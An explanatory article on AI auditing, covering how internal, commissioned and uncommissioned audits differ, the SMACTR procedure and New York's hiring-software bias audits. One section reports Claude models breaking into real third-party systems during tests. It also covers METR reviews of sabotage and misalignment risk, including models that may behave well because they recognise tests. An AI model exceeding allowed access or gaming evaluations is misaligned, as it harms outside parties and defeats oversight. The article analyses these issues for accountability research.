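# Internal, external and user-involved audits of AI systems: whose perspective an audit takes

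## What an AI audit is and who can carry one out

In an AI audit, people who did not build an AI system check it against stated expectations, so that someone is held accountable for how it behaves. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot, or software that selects posts for a social media feed. The auditors may be employees of the company that made it, consultants who sell audits, or journalists, academics and members of the public acting without the company's invitation.

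AI auditing grew out of two older practices. The first is the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send matched testers or letters to the same landlords or employers and compare how each fares. Economists in the US housing department developed the method in the 1970s, and *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing online platforms in a similar way. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the idea further back, to studies of discrimination that US civic groups ran with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s. The second practice is the inspection of company accounts, aircraft and medical devices, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) drew on for its procedure for audits inside technology companies.

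Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define the term more narrowly as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its stated or implied aim. Independence excludes the engineers who built the system, but a separate team in the same company qualifies. The target must be a particular product, or an open-source model or dataset that stands in for one, so a model that researchers trained themselves to make a theoretical point does not count. The definition also excludes papers about fairness in the abstract that nobody could use to judge a real system. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that an audit's findings may no longer apply once the developer updates or reconfigures the system.

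Other papers define an audit more strictly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires a qualified auditor who examines an organisation's records, claims and conduct as well as its technology. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires a verdict, such as pass or fail, and so distinguishes audits from risk assessments, which end in an open list of concerns. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, reserves the word for work by independent auditors who follow a standard systematically and examine the whole system, and calls anything less an evaluation. These stricter definitions suit a regulator who has to rely on a certificate. They would also exclude most of what ordinary users do when they investigate a system, so the broader definition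 is more useful for comparing all kinds of auditors.

### The four stages

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tools that auditors use into seven stages of work. Birhane and colleagues condense these into four and add that some audits skip a stage. A hiring tool is one example of a system that could be audited. One company sells a program that scores résumés, and an employer interviews only the applicants with high scores.

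The first stage is harms discovery, in which auditors decide which system to examine, whom it might hurt and how. This can take some investigation because, as *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) points out, it is not always clear that there is an AI system to examine. An applicant who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether a person or a program read the résumé. Complaints from rejected applicants may start the audit, or the auditors may look for harms themselves. Suppose they suspect that the program favours men.

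Next they choose a standard, which means writing down what result would be acceptable. "Treat applicants fairly" is a standard of a sort, and companies' published AI principles are often no more precise. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, is much tighter. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets through:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group that does best

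A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

In performance analysis, auditors take the measurement. If 200 men and 100 women apply, and the program selects 100 of the men and 35 of the women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, the ratio is 0.70, and the program fails. If it selected 42 women, the ratio would be 0.84 and the program would pass. Auditors might take these counts from the employer's records, or submit pairs of invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. They might also read documents and interview people.

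The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and five men and three women are selected, the ratio is 0.60, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.80. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest using a statistical hypothesis test. The auditors start from a presumption, for instance that the program complies, and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The threshold they set determines how often they will accuse a compliant program or clear a noncompliant one. The choice of presumption also matters, because whoever wants to overturn it has to provide the evidence.

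An audit ends with communication and advocacy, when the auditors take their results to the vendor's engineers, the employer's lawyers, a regulator or a newspaper. Ojewale and colleagues count these as two separate stages. Advocacy deserves attention because *Can AI be Accountable?* treats it as the point where sanctions come in, and an audit that has no consequences for anyone does little for accountability.

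### Internal, external and third-party

Authors define "internal", "external" and "third-party" auditors differently. In 2018, Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a third-party audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines audits by contractors as second-party, so this would be a second-party audit under its scheme. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract internal, which would include the consultancy. Cen and Alur would call the consultancy external, because they use "external" for outsiders the organisation hires and "third-party" for outsiders it does not hire.

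The same confusion affects audits required by law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must undergo yearly audits by what the act calls "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues class these audits as internal, while Cen and Alur class them as external.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) classes audit firms, researchers and civil society groups as external auditors, leaving only the organisation's own team as internal. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) keeps the first-, second- and third-party labels and includes users and affected communities among the possible third parties.

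| Source | The organisation's own staff | Outsiders under contract | Outsiders without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?*; Hartmann and colleagues | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Lam and colleagues | internal | external if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, otherwise internal | external if they have formal access, otherwise not conventionally an audit |
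| Terms from here on | internal | commissioned external | uncommissioned external |

Who counts as a third party matters because calling a report "third-party" implies that it can be trusted. When pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening, marketed a study of its own product as a third-party audit, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. The company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

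Lam and colleagues would settle such cases by looking at safeguards: whether the auditor may sell the client other services, whether it is liable for false assurance, and perhaps whether a government picks it. This is arguably closer to what readers of an audit report want to know. But deciding whether safeguards are strong enough takes judgement, so the terms in the last row depend instead on whether there is a contract, which can be checked if the parties disclose it. In an *internal audit*, staff of the organisation that develops or deploys the system do the work. In a *commissioned external audit*, an outside party works under contract to that organisation, whether the organisation volunteered or a law obliged it. In an *uncommissioned external audit*, outsiders work without such a contract. This includes a regulator that inspects on its own authority, although it can demand records and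 a journalist or campaigner cannot.

The fourth kind, the *user-involved audit*, is defined separately from the other three, by whether the people who use a system, or whom it helps make decisions about, take part in setting the questions, producing the evidence or judging the results. It can therefore overlap with any of the others. If the résumé vendor's audit team invites applicants to try out the program on tasks the team has written, the audit is internal and user-involved, at the *developer-led* end of a range. If rejected applicants compare notes online and choose for themselves what to investigate, it is uncommissioned and *user-led*. Researchers have named parts of this range. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) uses the term "user-engaged auditing", and attributes to Shen and colleagues the term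 "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect and question harmful behaviour during ordinary use.

### The people around a system

The word "user" is ambiguous. In the hiring example, the *developer* is the company that built the scoring program, and the *deployer* is the employer that adopts it. The *end user* is the recruiter who reads the scores. The applicant is a *decision subject*, a person the system helps make a decision about. *Information That Matters* (2024) describes decision subjects as people who might want to contest or change an automated decision but do not necessarily use the system, and treats them separately from the professionals who would operate it.

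Some cases are harder to classify. If the vendor built its program on another company's language model, Brundage and colleagues would not call the vendor a developer of that model unless it had significantly extended what the model can do. On social media, one person is often both end user and decision subject, since the platform ranks what they read and decides whether their posts stay up. In hiring, lending or policing, different people usually hold the two roles, so a method that works with social media users may not work there.

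Some *affected non-users* belong to neither group because the system decides nothing about them. For example, a parent hears that the program marks down career breaks and so never applies. There is no score or record of a rejection for that parent, but the program has still affected them. The term *affected people* covers these non-users as well as end users and decision subjects.

An employer can thus say truthfully that it involved users in its audit when it consulted only recruiters. Recruiters would quickly notice a weak candidate near the top of the list, but would be unlikely to notice a strong one whom the program had screened out before they looked. Raji and colleagues make the same point about policing software, whose makers naturally attend to the police who use it, although the community whose safety is at stake may have different expectations. Each group has its own *situated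 knowledge*, meaning what people know because of their position and experience. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) attributes end users' ability to help identify harms to their lived experience, and by the same reasoning one group's experience cannot substitute for another's.

### Where a perspective enters

The person who asks the question begins to shape an audit's perspective before anyone measures anything. When an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, its lawyers want to know whether the program exposes the firm to a lawsuit. Recruiters want to know whether it finds good people, and an applicant may just want to know whether a person read the résumé. These are all fair questions, and they lead to different audits.

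The perspective an audit takes influences what it counts as harm, but defining harm is still a separate choice. Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors work from a limited set of legal requirements and the company's own principles, so they tend to prioritize the concerns of regulators and customers. They add that regulators and institutions often understand hate speech differently from the people who receive it. Hartmann and colleagues repeat a question that any auditor has to settle: "Which harms count, and how are they defined?" Cen and Alur reasonably take the criteria as given, since they are studying what access auditors need. In practice, someone has to write the criteria, and people affected by the system, such as rejected applicants, seldom get to do so.

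An audit's findings also depend on whose data the auditors use. The employer's records cover only people who applied, so the parent with the career break is missing from them. If the employer never asked applicants about disability, auditors cannot calculate an impact ratio for disabled applicants. Tests with invented résumés avoid some of these gaps, but Vecchione and colleagues note that such tests usually stop at the invitation to interview and leave out jobs that people fill through acquaintances.

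The choice of measure can affect whose judgement an audit relies on. The four-fifths rule compares the share of each group that gets through, regardless of whether those who failed were qualified. An auditor who cares about qualifications would compare error rates instead, but would then need someone to decide who was qualified. This is usually the employer, whose past judgements the applicants may distrust.

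Finally, audits differ in who receives the report. Internal auditors communicate mainly with colleagues, so the results reach people who can change the product before launch. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, see the full text, while others get a summary or a redacted version. Decision subjects have low priority under this proposal. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommend in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that deployers notify people when an algorithm takes part in a decision about them. Without such a notice, an applicant could read a published audit of a scoring program without knowing that the program was used in their own rejection.

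## Internal audits: how an organisation examines its own system

Outsiders can usually examine an AI system only after its release, when it may already have hurt someone. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit procedure that starts while engineers are still building the product and managers can still cancel it. The auditors check the project against the company's declared principles. Ordinary quality testing is not enough for this, because software can pass every engineering test and still treat people unfairly.

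The procedure is called SMACTR, for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Every stage produces documents, called artifacts, so that a later reader can work out who decided what and why. Raji and colleagues approvingly describe the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

### The five stages of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues show how the stages fit together by inventing a consultancy called Company X, whose five principles cover transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Company X has two clients. One runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture automatically when a customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

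In the scoping stage, the auditors hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms which principles it follows. The auditors then write a social impact assessment, which covers how the product might change people's lives and how severe any harm would be, and an ethical review of whether the project fits the principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers cannot always see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers whether they might later regret their first verdict. The auditors see little at stake with the photo booth beyond inconvenience and a few excluded or dissatisfied customers, while for the screening tool they have to consider children's deaths and the separation of families.

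In the mapping stage, auditors find out who is building the product and how. They interview engineers, review the design history, list the people involved, and map the system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a technique from safety engineering in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a product could fail and the consequences of each.

The photo booth now looks less harmless, because its camera might never fire for some autistic people, who express emotion differently, or for people from cultures where it isn't usual to smile for formal photographs. The screening tool has a harder problem, because reducing one kind of error increases the other. A false alarm can break up a family that might have recovered, and a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. Engineers have to choose which error to reduce. They can't settle that with a metric, so the auditors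 use the interviews to find out what the engineers chose and what values guided the choice.

Next the auditors collect documents, using a checklist of what should exist. Two kinds are especially useful. A model card records how engineers built a model, what they intend it for and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and what it contains. These documents may be scattered across teams or missing. If they are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them, or may write them themselves. The auditors realise from the smile detector's model card that somebody could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. They learn from the datasheet for CelebA, the set of face photographs used for the detector, that about 78% of the people pictured are 45 or younger, which is a good reason to test the booth on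 older customers.

Testing begins with the worst risks in the FMEA. The auditors try to make the system fail, for instance by feeding the smile detector images designed to confuse it. They run the screening tool on varied profiles and check whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They record the results in a risk chart, grading each risk high, mid or low by likelihood and severity. In the worked example, the smile detector performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. The booth also collects biometric data, which puts privacy at risk.

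In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles and finish the risk analysis. They and the engineers write a plan to fix the problems. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea that Raji and colleagues took from medical device regulation, and the auditors condense the file into a summary report. Company X might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and tell customers how it stores their pictures. It can then go ahead with the smile detector, but it may well shelve or cancel the screening tool.

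Both clients are fictional, so the example shows how the documents connect, but it cannot show that real auditors would have caught these problems or that real managers would have listened. Engineers who learn that their model works less well for one group will want to know how large a gap is acceptable, but Raji and colleagues say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also don't address how a company chooses which systems to audit, which matters because the easiest way to avoid a bad finding is never to start the audit.

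### What insiders can see and change

A journalist who tries the finished photo booth could notice and report that it ignores some customers, but would have trouble telling whether the fault lay in the training data, the model or the camera. Company X's auditors can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They can also talk to the engineers. Raji and colleagues emphasise these conversations because decisions in a large project can each be sensible on their own and still combine badly, which nobody could see from the outputs alone.

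Some faults may leave no trace in the finished product. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that are imperceptible in the final model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because they cannot tell from the end result whether it is safe. They also describe a check that only works from inside the process. Before training, developers write down what they expect a model to be able to do, and afterwards they compare this prediction with the result. A model that can do much more than predicted needs a closer look.

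The other advantage is that insiders can act before release. Providers of many high-risk systems under the EU AI Act likewise assess their own compliance before putting the systems on the market. At that stage, a problem can sometimes be fixed without changing the model. Making the smile trigger optional, for example, is a design change that costs little before the booths ship and more after they are installed in shopping centres.

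### What insiders miss

Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and their own example shows how this can shape a judgement. They introduce the photo booth as a case in which the worst outcome is a lack of customer satisfaction. That describes a loss to the company and treats a person whom the camera cannot read as an unhappy customer. The auditors correct this at the mapping stage, when somebody thinks of autistic people. But Raji and colleagues allow companies to run a lighter version of the process, and a hurried team that trusted its first impression could easily have approved the booth.

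The standard creates a similar difficulty. In SMACTR, a risk is a failure to meet one of the company's principles, so auditors may have nowhere to record a harm that the principles do not mention. For example, it is unclear which of Company X's five principles the automatic booths would breach if they put photographers out of work.

Internal auditors also depend on their employer to act on what they find. In SMACTR they inform the decision to launch but do not make it. If managers set a finding aside, the public will probably never hear of it, and outsiders cannot tell a company that audits carefully from one that audits superficially. Manheim and colleagues describe companies' self-audits as voluntary and often ignored. They note that other safety-critical industries have tried to strengthen the position of employees who see a problem. In crewed spaceflight, organisations gave lower-level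 decision-makers more veto power, and US aviation regulators consider how employees perceive their company's safety culture.

Even a determined team with a supportive employer can miss things because its members think alike. Designers picture an idealised version of their product, but people use it differently. Twitter tested its image-cropping program before launch and did not find the bias that users later reported. Manheim and colleagues give an example from language models, whose developers originally assumed that a model that only produced text could not carry out multi-stage projects. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT did this by linking multiple instances of a model. Internal audits had not tested for this because they looked at how people were using the models at the time.

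Anthropic's Claude models broke into real third-party computer systems during some cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

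The company's staff could search on a scale that no outsider could have managed, and they published their own mistake, but they found it only because someone else was about to look. Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents also suited the company. In a letter to the US Congress, it said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the models had bad goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the letter among criticisms of the company, and notes that Anthropic later walked it back and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

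### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes internal assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has re-examined several of them. One concern is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and might, for example, sabotage the work the company gives it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated this risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, received written answers to questions and interviewed staff.

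METR did not always accept Anthropic's reasoning in the reviews that followed. In a review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to detect a misaligned model. In a later review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models that automate research was very low.

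Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, points out that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

The report makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is small. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to limit some kinds of harm, though it is less sure they would work against a model with such misalignment.

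Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four arguments, each of which it says supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. More than one of the four could fail if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

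METR's assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20, 2026. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments without changing any conclusions.

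The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

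So Anthropic can truthfully say that METR agreed with its rating. But that agreement holds only while capabilities remain limited, and Anthropic is working to remove those limits. The finding about monitoring is also awkward, because a careful reader of the public report would have come away with too favourable an impression and had no way to correct it.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the arrangement, which the company announced on October 15. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Auditors can therefore see what insiders see without being employees, if the company is willing. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

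The company kept the right to redact confidential information, though, and exercised that right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and its August report includes a revised one for the automation of AI research.

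### Safety-washing and the case for internal records

Manheim and colleagues argue that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", meaning that a company runs checks to look safe. Their first reason is that nobody obliges the company to audit itself or to act on the results. They add that there is no credible common standard for what an audit has to include, and little trust in standards that the industry writes for itself. Tests also go out of date quickly. Within a year, for example, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT and added images to what had been a text-only product.

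They propose an independent board that would keep audit standards current, as comparable bodies do in accounting and aviation. They also point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results. Raji and colleagues also warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

Raji and colleagues answer that internal audits leave records outsiders can use. If a company has no model cards, design history or test logs, an outside auditor can do little except try out the product. Manheim and colleagues accept this point and praise Raji and colleagues for it, but they object to using internal audits as a substitute for outside ones.

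The Anthropic case supports the reply quite well. METR's October reviewers had only an internal report to work from, and it was enough for them to conclude that the methods were inadequate and the monitoring weaker than it looked. A company that only wanted to appear safe would have been wiser to withhold the report. But Anthropic volunteered for scrutiny, and its example is not evidence about companies that keep no such records or show them to nobody. Even in this case, the public has to trust METR's account of much of what it saw.

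Access may not be enough. An auditor can count the customers a smile detector missed, but the risk of losing control of AI is harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for this risk, because companies do not make standardised claims about it that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Developers report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. METR had wider access and met a similar problem. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

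## Commissioned external audits: independence, access and legal requirements

A company that hires an outside auditor picks the auditor, pays the fee, and settles in the contract what the auditor may examine and who may read the report. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Some laws now require companies to hire an auditor, but they mostly leave these choices to the company.

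### What the contract decides

HireVue sells software that interviews and assesses job candidates. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy that specialises in bias audits. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Raji and colleagues point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the documents covered only one of HireVue's assessments, and that ORCAA did not independently evaluate the data or the models. HireVue controlled the scope of the audit and the publicity about its results. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

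pymetrics gave its auditors much better access. They examined its code, tested the program on deliberately biased data, and presented their methods and results at an academic conference. But they worked under an arrangement they called a "cooperative audit", in which pymetrics helped frame the questions. Other researchers could read how the auditors had reached their answers, but could not tell whether the company had steered them away from other questions.

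Unless a law sets the criteria, the client and the auditor also have to agree on them. Raji and colleagues recommend precise criteria: an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than "Is there bias?" A precise question makes the result easier to act on, but it also leaves out other problems. Critics accused HireVue of concentrating on fairness and drawing attention away from privacy and whether the product works, among other issues.

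Raji and colleagues conclude that an external audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the client selects and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has little obligation to act on the findings.

### What auditors say about their work

Hired auditors can have the same conflict of interest as employees, and they may have less access to the information they need. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or touched on AI audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. None of the internal auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or technical details, but 58% of the auditors working under contract did. That percentage comes from a small group, since only 16 respondents had worked as contractors.

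Auditors of all kinds had trouble getting companies to act. Most of the 56 respondents who had taken part in an audit had recommended changes that nobody made. Asked about unmet needs, 28 of 43 auditors said that companies would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. Liz O'Sullivan, the chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, said that some legal teams feel safer from lawsuits if they don't know how much their models discriminate. When the researchers asked for links to audit results, only four auditors sent one, and several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

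In the survey, 19 of 46 auditors (41%) said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm from a system, but only two (4%) supplied documentation showing they had done so. This gap may overstate how many failed to involve them, because some auditors may have done so but been unable to share the evidence. Others may have been unable to involve them, since 15 of 43 said they lacked access to people who had used or would use the system.

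Consulting people doesn't guarantee that anything changes. The head of internal audit at a social media company described design workshops that led to a few product tweaks. This auditor had never seen the results "translate into model and into code and into data".

### Safeguards from other industries

Accountants, factory inspectors and food inspectors have faced the same conflicts of interest for much longer, so Raji and colleagues looked at what had worked for them. The strongest evidence concerns payment. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firms paid them. Similarly, studies of vehicle testing found that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and that emissions testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest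 that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay.

An auditor who hopes to sell the client something else has another reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen received both audit and consulting fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Many people think the auditor's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the scandal. One study found that emissions testing stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. However, a study of experts who advise companies facing a takeover found no such effect on the quality of their reports. After Enron, US lawmakers created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, which could ban auditors from selling other services to their clients.

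An auditor's familiarity with a firm is harder to deal with. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. The obvious remedy is to rotate auditors, but the evidence for rotation is mixed, because auditors also learn how a firm works over time. An auditor of a large advertising platform might need months to understand its data, and a replacement would have to start again.

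Auditors also need access that the client cannot control. Patients in 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods, presumably because the hospitals knew that inspectors were coming. An analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers audits found that the accounting firm had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. An AI company could similarly choose which test data or staff an auditor sees.

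Training and common standards help auditors reach consistent verdicts. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes without thinking.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the safeguards may depend on one another. For example, access may help only if the auditor is independent enough to use it. The comparison with pollution is also less secure because researchers can remeasure a factory's emissions to check the auditor's result, but there is often no agreed measurement of whether an AI system is fair.

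The survey respondents in *Who Audits the Auditors?* were less keen on some of these reforms. They ranked a law requiring audits first, a duty to notify people about automated decisions second, and formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom. They were almost evenly split on whether a law should define exactly what an audit involves. O'Sullivan worried that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous auditing businesses, while Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. New York City's law on hiring software gives some support to both concerns.

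### How a New York bias audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers that use AI or statistical software to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. These employers must have the software audited every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates that they use it.

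The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* disqualifies auditors who have helped develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, they also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a significant financial interest in either. The definition of independence does not mention selling the client other services, or limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client. *Auditing Work* (2024) explains that the employer hires the auditor. The fee therefore evidently doesn't count as a forbidden interest, even though, of these conflicts, being paid by the client has the strongest evidence against it.

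Cen and Alur note that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their hiring software, so they and the auditors they hire usually cannot inspect the vendor's training data.

The city is much more specific about the arithmetic, which it sets out in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. Suppose the software selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 100 of 250 from another:

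| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| B | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |

The ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The combinations can reveal gaps that the separate categories hide. In the city's worked example, the software selects women almost as often as men, with a ratio of 0.979, but it selects only 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a ratio of 0.789. That is the only ratio in the example below 0.8, and the auditor could leave it out. The rules allow auditors to omit the ratio for any group that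 makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

The statistical case for the exemption is reasonable, because if the software had selected just one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have been about 0.90. But the exemption gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Some software scores candidates and leaves the employer to set the cut-off. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be misleading if the employer's cut-off is much higher. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

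### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits under the law. By early November 2024, they had found 116, in 44 reports. The city has no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

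Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make by supposing that they all belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

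In the example with groups A and B, suppose another 50 applicants gave no information and all belonged to group A. If the software rejected all 50, group A's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 250, or 24%, and its ratio would fall to 0.60. If the software selected all 50, group A's rate would be 110 ÷ 250, or 44%, which is higher than group B's.

In the worst case, where the missing applicants all come from one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is a good reason not to treat a ratio slightly above 0.8 as a clean result.

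Some audits may not have used any data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one auditor generated scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually look fair whatever the software does. Yet companies have made sweeping claims about their audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

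### What a rejected applicant cannot learn

An applicant from group A who finds the audit can see that the software selects people in that group less often. They cannot find out whether it made a mistake in their own case. They also cannot tell whether equally qualified applicants from group B did better, because the auditor does not measure qualifications.

An audit's figures may not come from the employer that rejected the applicant. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same software, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit. In 62% of audits, they could not identify the job for which the employer used the software.

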